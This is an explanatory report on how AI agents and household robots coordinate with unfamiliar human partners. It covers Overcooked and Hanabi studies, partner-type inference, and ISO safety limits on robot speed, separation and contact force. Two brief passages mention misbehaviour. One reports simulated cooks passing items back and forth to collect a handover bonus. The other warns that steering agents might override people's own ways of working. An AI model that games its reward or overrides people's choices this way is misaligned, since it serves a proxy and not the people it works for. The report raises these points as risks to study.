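Wider practice more than doubled the scores with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures in this game, which is a little too strong for Coordination Ring. Agents with wider practice scored 71 points more there with their own partners (269) than with unfamiliar ones, so a good part of the gap remained.

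All the partners in the table were programs, but people can cause the same problems. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents from the 2019 study, putting plates on several counters was enough to confuse the agents. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. Even the agents trained with human data had such problems in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen.

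Conventions matter more when one partner knows something that the other does not. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which the cooks see only part of the room and the recipe changes. In one of these kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe. Agents trained by self-play averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with unfamiliar ones. They had learned to signal the recipe, for example by putting an ingredient on a particular counter, so a new partner often cooked the wrong dish and lost points. Wider practice raised the average with unfamiliar partners only to −17. Homes are more like these kitchens than the old ones, because a person and a robot often cannot see each other's plans.

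Jha and colleagues' results narrow the 2019 conclusion further. They trained agents by self-play in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens, then tested them with 80 people in two kitchens the agents had never seen. These agents scored higher than ordinary self-play agents that had practised in those two kitchens. Self-play seems to fail mainly because agents practise in too narrow a range of settings, rather than because they practise with copies of themselves.

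### The 2025 Hanabi challenge

In Hanabi, the gap between self-play and human play remains large. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a public test of ad hoc teamwork, the wider problem of working with teammates without prior agreement. They trained simulated players on more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi community, and each competing agent plays 1,000 games with them. Competitors may use only about 3,000 human games to develop their agents.

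Pairs of the simulated players averaged 22.76 points in the two-player game, which shows what was possible. A self-play agent paired with them averaged 10.16. An agent that only imitated the small set of human games scored 2.12, because it failed whenever it met an unfamiliar position. An agent that practised with such an imitator, much as in the 2019 study, averaged 19.41, so practising with even a rough model of people helped a great deal.

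The winner in the two-player game, with 21.04 points, was trained without human data, using a method that discouraged private codes. This weakens a lesson people might draw from the 2019 work, that a good partner must have learned from human examples. The amount of human data also matters. With the full set of human games, the agent that practised with an imitator averaged 22.59 points, almost as many as the simulated players.

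With three players the results were worse. The self-play agent averaged 6.34 points, and the agent that practised with an imitator of the small data set averaged 11.89. The best entry, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 14.62, though over only 100 games. It is a language model with no special training in Hanabi. The simulated players averaged 20.86. Newer language models may well do better.

The challenge has not yet tested its agents with live people, and all its human games come from players who follow the same published collection of conventions. These players combine the conventions in different ways, but they have much more in common than the people who might walk into a kitchen. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can work with experienced members of one community, and weaker evidence that it can work with anyone else.

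### People are slow, look away and change their habits

Some mismatches arise from wrong expectations about a person's speed rather than from secret codes. Carroll and colleagues found that much of the planner's loss seemed to come from expecting its partner to move as efficiently as possible, when people played much more slowly. A robot carrying a tray might turn towards a worktop, expecting the man standing there to move away within a second. If his hip hurts and he needs three seconds, he will still be in the way when the robot arrives.

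People also see less than many simulated partners do. In the original Overcooked kitchens, both cooks can see the whole kitchen at all times. A robot trained with partners that always see it may rely on a person to keep clear, even when she has her head in the fridge and does not know the robot is behind her.

People also change their strategies. Dizdarević and colleagues note that Hanabi players often mix and adapt their conventions within a single game. At home, someone who normally carries the plates to the table may leave them for the robot when she is tired. A model of her average behaviour could be wrong both when she is tired and when she is not.

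People also learn how the machine behaves. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area even when a person was in the way, and the players learned to stay off that route. Carroll and colleagues suspect this learning is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with the simulated human, which could not learn. The agent trained with human data gained less from people adapting, since the partner it trained with had never adapted to it.

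A rising team score may therefore mean only that the person is doing more of the adjusting. That is tolerable in a game, and perhaps for a healthy owner who gets used to walking around her robot, but someone who cannot move aside cannot make that adjustment. Dizdarević and colleagues describe rigid conventions as a possible safety risk when people cannot adapt to them.

### Lost points and injuries

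These games can show that a partner's unfamiliar behaviour makes a skilled agent fail, but not how often a robot would hurt anyone. Cooks who collide in Overcooked lose only time, and players who misunderstand a hint in Hanabi lose a few points. Whether a machine's failure is dangerous depends on what it is holding, how fast it is moving and what it does next.

A higher score doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. In Jha and colleagues' study, the highest-scoring agent bumped into people more often than the agent trained in many kitchens, which was better at getting out of the way and which people found less frustrating. In a real kitchen, where a collision could spill soup, the lower-scoring agent might well be the better choice.

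The risk of harm also changes when a machine should rely on a person. In the payoff example, the risky plan was worth taking if the person was more than 29% likely to cooperate, because even the worst outcome scored 1 point. If that outcome were a scald that counted as −50, the plan would be better than the safe option only if 8p − 50(1 − p) > 3, which requires the probability of cooperation, p, to be above 91%. Training on soup deliveries alone would give an agent no incentive to learn this higher threshold.

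## How can a machine adapt to a new partner, and how well does it work?

Self-play gives a machine narrow experience, and researchers have tried three remedies. They train the machine with many different simulated partners, train it in many different environments, or have it infer during the task what type of partner it is working with.

Zero-shot coordination is the part of ad hoc teamwork in which the partners have not practised together. Jha and colleagues use the term more strictly, for partners trained separately with the same learning method. In ad hoc teamwork, the partners may also be people, or programs built differently. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that zero-shot coordination also assumes both partners have the same known goal, while in ad hoc teamwork their goals may differ.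 A robot's first breakfast with a new owner tests zero-shot coordination in the broader sense. By the twentieth breakfast they have practised together, but it is still ad hoc teamwork if they never agreed who does what.

### Many simulated partners

In population training, the machine practises with many partners instead of a single copy of itself. In a common version, Fictitious Co-Play, researchers train several agents by self-play and save each one at several stages of its training. A new agent then practises with all the saved versions. The partly trained ones act like unskilled partners, and the fully trained ones may have different conventions because they learned separately. Another version, Maximum Entropy Population training, rewards agents for acting differently from the rest of the population.

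Researchers can also give simulated partners preferences. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained 24 simulated cooks for a harder version of the game Overcooked. One cook might earn 20 extra points each time it washed a plate, while another might lose 30 for doing the same. A machine that practises with both has to work with a partner that always washes up and one that never does.

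No such group of training partners can include everyone's habits. Sheng and Paleja (2026) add in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that an agent trained to suit every partner may settle on one fixed routine. It may then work adequately with most people but struggle to maintain a better way of working once the team has found one.

### Partners with human limits

Simulated partners are also usually much quicker than people. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) described simulated partners with human-like delays and imperfect perception. The researchers used a spacecraft-landing video game in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

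Each simulated partner sees the game with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds. Its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, and it has to pause for 120 to 150 milliseconds between inputs. It also detects changes in the craft's speed only when they reach roughly 7% to 11%, depending on the partner.

In a pilot study, twenty people who were new to the game played it alone. The limited agents played more like them than the unlimited agents did on 15 of 22 measures. For example, people pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the limited agents and 6.12 for the unlimited ones. But the limited agents still corrected a tilt much faster than people did, taking 131 milliseconds rather than 286. The twenty people came from the researchers' department and its circle of colleagues. Someone recovering from a stroke would probably be slower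 than any of the simulated partners, whose average delay between seeing and acting varied by only about 50 milliseconds.

Simmons and colleagues trained one group of agents with these limited partners and others with more conventional populations, then tested them all with new simulated partners. Overall scores were about equal, at 250.8 points for the new method and 251.7 and 244.4 for two kinds of population training. When the test partners came from a different method than the training partners, the conventionally trained agents lost 35 and 48 points, while those trained with limited partners gained 63. That gain overstates the new method's benefit, because the limited partners were the hardest for every agent, so any change of partner made the game easier.

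The paper appeared before a planned study with 100 people. Until that study's results are available, there is no direct evidence that practising with slow, imperfect partners makes a machine work better with people.

### Many kitchens

Jha and colleagues train agents by self-play in many different kitchens, a method they call cross-environment cooperation. A small game shows why this might help. Two players start on opposite sides of an empty grid and score when they stand on different green squares. A pair trained by self-play may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails with a stranger who learned the reverse. Population training can teach an agent to go wherever its partner does not, but that agent fails if the squares are somewhere else. The researchers moved the squares and the players at random for every game, so no fixed route could work. Agents trained this way averaged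 0.931 with strangers, while perfect play would score 0.955.

The team then built a generator that could produce about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen, whether with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, scored no points with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens. E3T is a leading method that adds randomness to the practice partner and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. A household robot with the same weakness might be useless in the buyer's home even if it cooperated well in the showroom.

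After extra practice in one kitchen, the cross-environment agents did better with unfamiliar partners there but worse in new kitchens. Similarly, a robot that a manufacturer fine-tunes for one home could work better there but worse after its owner moves.

In Jha and colleagues' 80-person test, teams with a cross-environment agent scored significantly more than teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < 0.001), even though the cross-environment agent had not practised in those kitchens and the Fictitious Co-Play agent had. They scored less than teams with E3T, which had also practised there. But people rated the cross-environment agents best at adapting to them and most consistent in their actions. These agents went along with what people were doing even when it was a poor plan. The researchers think this lowered their scores, so a lower score can mean that the machine let the person decide.

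### Inferring the partner's type

Li and colleagues' system, TALENTS, explicitly estimates how its partner is playing and adapts to it. They built the system in four steps, without training it on any games played by people.

1. They recorded 500 to 700 games between simulated cooks and trained a network called a variational autoencoder on them. It compresses 50 steps of a cook's play into eight numbers, then uses those numbers and the current state of the kitchen to predict the cook's next actions. Cooks who play alike end up with similar numbers.
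2. A clustering program sorted the results into groups, each of which stands for a strategy. The researchers chose the number of groups that separated them most cleanly, which was 11 in one kitchen.
3. For each training game, the program picked a strategy and used the network to generate a partner that played it. The cooperating agent knew which strategy it faced and learned which actions to favour in response.
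4. With a new partner, nobody tells the agent the strategy. At each step it predicts what a partner of every type would do, watches what the real partner does, and gives more weight to the types that predicted it well. It then plays the response to the type with the most weight.

### How quickly should the machine change its mind?

Suppose a robot clears the table with a woman who usually carries the plates to the kitchen but leaves them for the robot when her hip hurts. The robot models her as either a "carrier", who takes each plate with probability 0.8, or a "leaver", who takes each plate with probability 0.2. It initially assigns the two types equal probability.

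Each plate she carries multiplies the odds in favour of "carrier" by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After ten plates the odds are 4¹⁰, about a million to one. Then her hip starts to hurt and she leaves every plate. Each plate she leaves divides the odds by 4, so plain updating needs ten of them to return to even odds. Until then, the robot keeps predicting that she will carry plates she has left for it.

TALENTS avoids this with an algorithm called fixed share. After each update, it takes a fraction of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the types:

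new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K

Here α is the fraction shared and K is the number of types. If α is 5%, the robot's belief in "carrier" levels off at 96.7% instead of approaching certainty. The first three plates she leaves reduce it to 86.1%, then 60.2%, then 28.6%, so after the third plate the robot believes she is probably not a carrier.

False alarms are also more likely if the machine changes its estimate of a partner quickly. A true carrier still leaves one plate in five, and if her choices are independent, she will leave three in a row after about 155 plates on average. That is rare at the dinner table, but people in the cooking game take three or four actions a second, so an equally unlikely run would occur in less than a minute on average.

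TALENTS uses different settings from this example. It shares 40% of the weight at each step but gives each new observation less influence than plain updating would. Li and colleagues tested it by replacing the partner halfway through a game with one with a different strategy. TALENTS changed its response, while a version without the sharing step kept its old belief and scored lower in the second half.

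TALENTS responds to whichever partner type it rates most likely, however narrow the lead, so it acts the same way at 51% probability as at 97%. This would need to change in a robot. In a game, it might lose a few points at worst, but a robot carrying a hot pan should wait or ask when the probabilities are about even.

### How people got on with it

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, with TALENTS and two agents trained by population methods. Teams scored higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated TALENTS higher than the simpler comparison agent for smooth teamwork and trust.

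The choice of agent had a modest effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores after setting aside differences between players (partial eta squared, calculated from the test statistic). The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. That left roughly 85 people's scores and a little over 60 people's ratings, judging by the degrees of freedom in the tests.

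TALENTS did worst in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither cook can manage alone. With simulated partners it averaged 57 points there, compared with 79 for the simpler agent trained with the same population. Li and colleagues suspect that many of its practice partners were so unhelpful that the team rarely earned any points to learn from. This is discouraging for assistive robots, because a person who cannot lift a spoon also depends on a partner's help to eat.

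### Learning from the last few games

A machine can also adapt without sorting people into types. With in-context adaptation, a network stays fixed but its input includes a record of recent games, much as a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to use its last five games with a partner to choose the action that an agent trained for that partner would take.

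Thirty-six people each played eight rounds in a row with CooT and with three other agents, all in the same kitchen. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, against 53.0 with the next best agent. A soup earns 20 points, so the gain was about half a soup per game. CooT had the highest average rating for collaboration (4.0, against 3.4 for the runner-up), and half the participants chose it as their best partner. It led only slightly in ratings for adaptivity, 3.1 to 2.9.

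CooT had no record of its partner to draw on in the first game. When the researchers switched one simulated partner for another, it needed between one and six games to recover. If a game corresponds to a meal at home, a feeding robot could coordinate poorly with its user for up to six meals, which is a long time. CooT did worse with more than five games in its record, probably because the older ones showed how the partner used to play.

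### Won't or can't?

A robot may correctly predict what someone will do but infer the wrong reason for it. A man who always leaves the heavy saucepan for the robot may be dividing the work sensibly, or he may be unable to lift it. If he can't lift it, a robot that assumes he can may put the saucepan down beside him and rely on him to move it.

Tisnikar and colleagues tried to estimate directly what a partner can do. Their program tests many possible lists of the partner's abilities, such as picking up a plate or putting things away in the bedroom. For each list, it simulates how the machine and the partner would have done their last job together, and it keeps the lists whose simulations closely match what happened. Abilities estimated while tidying one room can then help the machine plan work in another, since someone who cannot lift a plate in the kitchen probably cannot lift one in the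 study.

In a simulated flat with 20 such abilities, the program had almost no errors left after five jobs. The simulated human corrected about 75% of the robot's actions at first, but by the end this had fallen below 5% for a partner with few abilities and below 30% for one with many. In a cooking game with ten abilities, the program still had about two of them wrong after five jobs.

Real people were harder to model because they often do a job in an unexpected order. In a test on 225 recorded games from 15 people, the estimates improved substantially when the program compared each game with several plausible plans instead of one. The program did not play with these people, so the test does not show whether it would have helped them.

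Two of its assumptions are doubtful for disabled users. The first is that a person either has an ability or lacks it, but someone with a sore wrist may manage a half-full pan in the morning and nothing by evening. The second is that the person can correct the robot whenever it does the wrong thing, which someone with a high spinal cord injury may be unable to do.

### Two people and one machine

A household robot may have to fit in with a couple who already have their own way of doing things. Sheng and Paleja tested a method they call influence-based team steering for such teams.

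The researchers first trained a pool of simulated teams. Each agent earned points for soup, plus a bonus when its action made a teammate more likely to do something useful next. A second network then learned to recognise which team in the pool a game resembled. Finally, the researchers trained the machine to steer games towards the better teams' style of play.

Suppose the pool has two teams, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the current game is rated 20% similar to the better team's play and 80% similar to the other's, its estimated quality is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the machine's next few actions raise the similarity to the better team to 60%, the estimate rises to 0.66, and the machine receives a bonus proportional to the gain of 0.24.

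The study had 30 participants aged 20 to 35. Ten played one-on-one with a machine, and the other 20 played in ten pairs with a machine as the third cook. Each person or pair played with the steering agent and two agents trained by population methods, in three kitchens.

For people playing alone, the steering agent's clear gain was in a kitchen where food has to pass along a chain of steps. They averaged 251 points with it, against 217 and 174 with the other agents. For pairs, the clear gain was in the three-cook version of Forced Coordination, where they averaged 479 points with the steering agent, against 435 and 423 with the others (p = 0.035 for both comparisons). Ten pairs is a very small sample, and nobody had to react quickly because the game moved on only after everyone had chosen. The pairs also trusted the machines less than they trusted each other.

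### The risks of adapting

All these studies took place in games or simulated homes. None tested its method, or any of the remedies below, on a physical robot.

A machine that learns from a person can learn a dangerous habit. If a man always tugs at his mug early, a robot may learn to loosen its grip sooner. This saves him time, but his wife may take the mug expecting the robot to hold on. A short memory, like CooT's five games, would help the robot drop the habit after he stopped tugging early, but not before. Sheng and Paleja recommend safety constraints and specialist oversight before anyone uses such agents in the real world. For the mug, a constraint could be a minimum grip that learning cannot change. Testing the original software cannot establish whether a robot is still safe after it has adapted.

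A machine can also learn bad habits from its reward. As a comparison, Sheng and Paleja gave three simulated cooks a bonus for every handover, and in some runs the cooks passed things back and forth to collect it. Cooks with the bonus averaged 48 points in one kitchen, compared with 105 for cooks without it. In a real kitchen, needless handovers would also increase the risk of dropping something hot.

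Steering changes the people as well as the machine. A husband might lay the table slowly because it is the one job he can still do. A robot trained to move households towards faster routines could take that job from him, and the measured result would improve. Sheng and Paleja warn that a badly aligned agent could disrupt the way people work with each other, or favour efficiency over what they want. To guard against this, they propose evaluating agents with data on people's preferences, but their own study tested only whether steering worked.

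Klein, Woods and colleagues argued long ago that the more a machine adapts, the harder it is to predict. A robot that changes its guess about a woman after three plates may wait for her one evening and reach past her the next. The human studies give some reassurance. TALENTS scored higher overall than the simpler agent on a trust questionnaire that asked whether its actions were reliable and predictable. In Jha and colleagues' study, people rated the same agents both most adaptive and most consistent. Those agents tend to keep out of the way, which helps with almost any partner and does not depend on a guess about who the partner is. Sharing less weight at each step would also make a robot like the one in the plate example steadier, but slower to adapt. Klein, Woods and colleagues advised partners to signal what they are about to do, but none of these experiments tested an agent that announced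 a change of plan.

The most serious risk for an unfamiliar partner is that the robot treats her as the nearest type it has. The weights on the types always add up to 100%, so one type can have a high weight even if all of them predict her badly. Suppose a woman with a tremor keeps doing things that one type gives a 2% chance and the other a 1% chance. After ten such actions, plain updating favours the first type by 1,024 to 1. With 5% sharing, that type still has a weight of about 95%, even though it gave each of her actions only a 2% chance.

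Li and colleagues describe a guarantee that, with an entirely new partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it has learned. This is reassuring only if that strategy closely resembles the new partner's. Wang and colleagues criticise PACE, a rival to their method CooT, for matching new partners to the ones it trained with. In their simulations, PACE averaged 36 points over five kitchens, while CooT averaged 69. But CooT also learned from a limited set of simulated partners, so avoiding this matching does not remove the dependence on training partners.

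It would be better to check whether any known type predicts the person's behaviour well enough. Tisnikar and colleagues' program already does part of this by rejecting every list of abilities whose simulated behaviour differs too much from what the person did. If it rejected every list, the robot could treat that as a warning that it has no adequate model of its partner, and apply the cautious limits that Pagliarani and colleagues propose for people a robot cannot identify.

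## How can a robot avoid injuring someone whose actions it predicts wrongly?

A robot without an adequate model of its partner can still be safe if the limits on its movement hold whatever that person does. Collaborative robots in factories already follow such limits, either staying far enough from people to stop before touching them or moving gently enough that a collision should not injure anyone.

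ISO 10218, a two-part standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization, contains the rules for both approaches. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition excludes consumer products for the home, so its numbers are guidance for household robots, not requirements.

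### Keeping enough distance to stop

Engineers call the distance-based approach speed and separation monitoring. The robot measures how far away the nearest person is, and slows down or stops if she comes too close. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the parts of the minimum distance, which add up to:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

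Here v_h is the speed at which the person could approach, and v_r is the robot's speed towards her. T_r is the time the robot needs to react, T_s the time it needs to brake, and S_s the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

Suppose a woman can walk at 1.6 metres a second, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly. She could cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before it stops. The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before it starts braking and 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 metres while braking. Together they could close a gap of about 0.77 metres, not counting any margins for the sensors.

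More than four fifths of that distance allows for the woman's possible movement. The rule assumes she might walk straight at the robot at any moment, so wrongly predicting whether she will turn round with a hot pan cannot cause a collision. But the rule also assumes a top speed for her. If a child runs at 3 metres a second, the same robot needs about 1.3 metres.

Designers can also keep the required distance manageable by assuming that people approach more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed that a person in its small workspace would approach at no more than 0.8 metres a second. With the paper's other values and a constant braking rate, the minimum distance is about 35 centimetres. It would be 53 centimetres if the person approached at 1.6 metres a second.

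In a narrow kitchen, such distances may leave no room to work. If the woman is washing up where the worktops are 1.2 metres apart, she takes up 35 centimetres and the robot 50, which leaves a gap of 35 centimetres when it passes behind her. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot needs more than twice that gap. If it slows to 0.1 metres a second and brakes at the same rate, it needs 27 centimetres plus the 12 centimetres of margins from *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, and the total of 39 is still more than the gap. The robot has to wait until she moves, ask her to let it through, or rely on another kind of protection.

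Factories have more space and can mark it out. In the cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. For example, if the warning field ends 1.8 metres from the robot and the protective field ends 0.8 metres from it, the robot runs at half speed when the person is 1.3 metres away. The scanner is mounted horizontally, which suits adults walking across a factory floor. At home, a similar scanner might miss a baby crawling below its beam or an arm reaching over a worktop.

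### Limiting the force of a collision

A robot that has to work within arm's reach of people needs a different protection, called power and force limiting, in which engineers accept that the robot may touch someone and limit how hard it can do so. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The limits also depend on whether the robot traps a body part or knocks it aside. Limits for brief impacts are at least twice those for sustained pressure, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

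The limits come largely from research on pain. In a study at the University of Mainz, researchers pressed on each body region of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. According to Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, the limits are based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. Taken literally, this means that three quarters of people have already begun to feel pain at that load, so the limits are meant to prevent injury rather than discomfort.

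What is safe for healthy adults may not be safe for some of the people a household robot will meet. An old woman's skin may tear under pressure that would only hurt a younger person. A man with a spinal cord injury may have no feeling in his hand and so not notice that the robot's gripper has trapped it.

Force depends on how the body gives way, which is hard to calculate in advance, so engineers often work with energy. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for soft tissue. When the spring is most compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed, and the energy stored in it is:

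E = ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person meet, m_R and m_H are the masses of the parts of each that effectively take part in the collision, and μ is the effective mass of the pair. Axelent, which makes machine guards, lists energy limits based on the ISO figures. They range from 0.11 joules for the face to 2.6 for the pelvis, with 0.23 for the skull and 1.6 for the chest.

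Suppose a light arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits someone's face at 0.5 metres a second, and the head has an effective mass of 4.5 kilograms. The reduced mass μ is then 1.8 kilograms and the collision energy E is about 0.23 joules, twice the limit for the face. For a heavy robot with an effective mass of 30 kilograms moving at the same speed, μ is 3.9 kilograms and E is 0.49 joules. To stay within the limit, the light arm would have to slow to 0.35 metres a second and the heavy robot to 0.24.

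The heavy robot has ten times the mass of the light arm but transfers only about twice as much energy to a person's head, because a head that is free to move gets pushed along. The robot's mass matters more when it hits a heavier part of the body. If a person's chest is treated as a 40-kilogram mass, the light arm transfers 0.35 joules, well within the limit of 1.6 joules, and the heavy robot transfers 2.1 joules, which exceeds it.

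A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1.4 metres a second, the walking speed quoted for the humanoid NEO, would transfer about 17 joules to someone's chest. This is ten times the limit, though NEO's padding would absorb some of the energy and not all of its mass would contribute to the impact. By the same calculation, a 70-kilogram person who walked into somebody at that speed would transfer about 25 joules. People bump into each other in corridors without much harm, so exceeding the limit does not mean that an injury is likely.

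The 2025 edition of the ISO text requires designers to carry out a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face, which Hartmann and colleagues report the earlier rules emphasised less. A household robot that reaches past a seated man at head height would therefore need this assessment as well as any general statement that its arm is gentle. The numerical limits are unchanged from a 2016 technical specification, according to Zanella and colleagues.

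Engineers also have to measure the impact, because a calculation can miss how the robot's controls respond. *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes the test. The engineer sets the robot to stop when it detects a force of, say, 50 newtons, then lets it hit a measuring device with a spring and padding that imitate the body. With one such device, the limits for the back of the hand are 250 newtons and 205 newtons per square centimetre. If the robot exceeds either, the engineer lowers its speed and repeats the test. IFA warns that many workplaces exceed the limits unnecessarily because somebody entered the wrong safety settings.

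These tests apply to a particular job as well as to the robot. Zanella and colleagues note that the 2025 edition no longer classifies robots themselves as collaborative, only their applications. An arm that passes with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a kitchen knife, and a bump too gentle to bruise someone can still spill hot coffee on them.

### Filters and frozen robots

A robot that must stop whenever a collision is possible may hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) measured it in simulation in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. With their settings, the ordinary separation rule lets an industrial arm approach a person at 0.56 metres a second from a metre away, but at only about 0.01 metres a second from half a metre away. The arm completed 41 laps of its route in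 just over four hours of simulated work near people.

Parma and colleagues replaced that rule with a safety filter. The filter takes the person's current speed and acceleration and computes how close the two would come if the robot braked at once. It subtracts the smallest distance allowed, and the result is a safety margin, h. A movement is acceptable only if it satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

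Engineers call h a control barrier function. The number γ sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin, h, and Parma and colleagues set it to 9.65 per second. When the margin is 10 centimetres, it may shrink by up to about 97 centimetres a second. At 1 centimetre, it may shrink by only about 10 centimetres a second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches the limit and does not have to stop suddenly there.

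With this filter, the simulated arm stayed close to its planned path, reached 93% of its target points and completed 789 laps, or one every 19 seconds. A simpler version let the arm swerve freely around people. The arm then completed 994 laps, but it missed 37% of its target points and swung into the space where the person was working. A robot that swerves like this may avoid the collision it predicted but surprise someone else.

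Parma and colleagues also tested the filter on a real ceiling-mounted UR10e arm, using a camera to track 18 points on a person's body. The arm strayed from its path by an average of 1.1 centimetres, compared with 2.3 for the version that swerved. But at times the arm was still moving towards the person after the separation had fallen below the permitted minimum. The person had moved too quickly for the filter's estimate, and the arm was braking but could not reverse instantly.

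Those moments weaken the paper's conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The guarantee holds if a person's acceleration stays roughly constant while the robot brakes, but people can lunge or stumble. Parma and colleagues suggest requiring a larger minimum distance, which would bring back some of the freezing. The simulation used recordings of people, so it could not show how they would react to the faster arm.

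A filter also has to finish its calculation in time. This one recalculated 500 times a second and failed to finish in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. After a failure, the arm repeated its previous command. Repeating a command for two thousandths of a second is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a robot that works all day would do it often, so someone needs to check what happens if several failures occur in a row.

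Some newer filters take account of what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues describe physical experiments in which a filter restricted a robot arm differently when the arm held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. As the lamp cord example showed, a filter cannot protect anyone from a danger its rules leave out.

The danger of a wrong prediction depends on how the robot uses it. Parma and colleagues' filter uses its estimate of a person's movement to let the arm move faster than the worst-case rule would allow, so a bad estimate can bring the arm too close. If a robot used predictions only to slow down more than that rule requires, a bad one would merely waste time, but the robot would be at least as likely to freeze as under the rule alone.

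### A forecast that widens when it fails

A robot can instead keep using its predictions but rely on them less when they turn out to be wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this while a person is walking nearby. The robot predicts that people usually take the shortest route to a goal, and gives each possible step a probability proportional to e^(β·Q), where Q is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal.

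The number β expresses how much confidence the robot has in this model. If β is large, the robot puts nearly all the probability on the most direct step. If β is zero, it treats every step as equally likely. After each step, the robot updates its belief about β:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × probability that β gave to the observed step

Suppose a man is walking to a door. He can go straight on or veer to either side, which would add 30 centimetres to his route, so Q is 0 for going straight on and −0.3 for veering. The robot considers only two values of β. At β = 10, it predicts a 91% chance that he will go straight on and a 4.5% chance that he will veer to each side. At β = 0.05, it predicts that all three options are about equally likely. So far he has walked directly towards the door, and the robot assigns a 90% probability to β = 10.

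He then steps left to avoid spilled coffee that the robot has not detected. The robot multiplies its prior belief in each setting by the probability of a left step under that setting, which gives 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.041 for the confident setting and 0.1 × 0.332 = 0.033 for the unsure setting. Dividing 0.041 by the sum of the two results gives a 55% belief in the confident setting. If he steps left again, that belief falls to 14%.

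As the robot's belief changes, its forecast widens. Before the man veers, the robot predicts a 7% chance that his next step will be to the right. That chance rises to 17% after he takes one step to the left and to 29% after two. The robot now has to leave room on both sides of him, although it has no information about the coffee.

The unsure setting works like a "none of the above" option, which the robot in the tremor example lacked. This setting lets Fisac and colleagues' robot infer that its whole model fits badly. In practice, the robot uses about ten values of β. It gradually discounts old evidence, so its confidence in the model can recover when the person becomes predictable again.

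To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people avoided a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further away than versions with β fixed at 10 or 0.05 and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. When the model was right, all three versions did about equally well.

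The researchers also flew a small real drone around a walking person, but they made the comparisons in simulation. The simulated drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres a second, and the recorded people could not react to it. The test therefore provides little evidence about situations where a person and a robot keep adjusting to each other, such as when they cook at the same stove.

When its confidence is low, the robot makes its widest forecast, which treats the person as wandering at random at a leisurely pace of about 1 metre a second. This forecast does not cover a toddler who runs straight at the robot, so the robot still needs a separation rule or contact limits in case the forecast fails.

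Designers also choose how much risk a robot may take. Fisac and colleagues' drone rejected plans with a predicted collision probability above 1%. If a household robot passed someone 20 times a day and every pass had a 1% risk of collision, it would hit somebody about once every five days. The risk on most passes would be much lower, but a threshold that suits a light drone is too high for a robot carrying a pan of boiling water. If designers lower the threshold, the robot can end up rejecting every route because the person might make any of many different movements, even if each is unlikely, and it freezes again.

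More recent methods also check whether the robot could still carry out a backup manoeuvre. Tsai and colleagues describe one, Predictive Semantic Safety, in which a model trained on images and text predicts what may happen next in a scene before the system makes this check. The check is useful only if the prediction comes early enough for the robot to finish the manoeuvre.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

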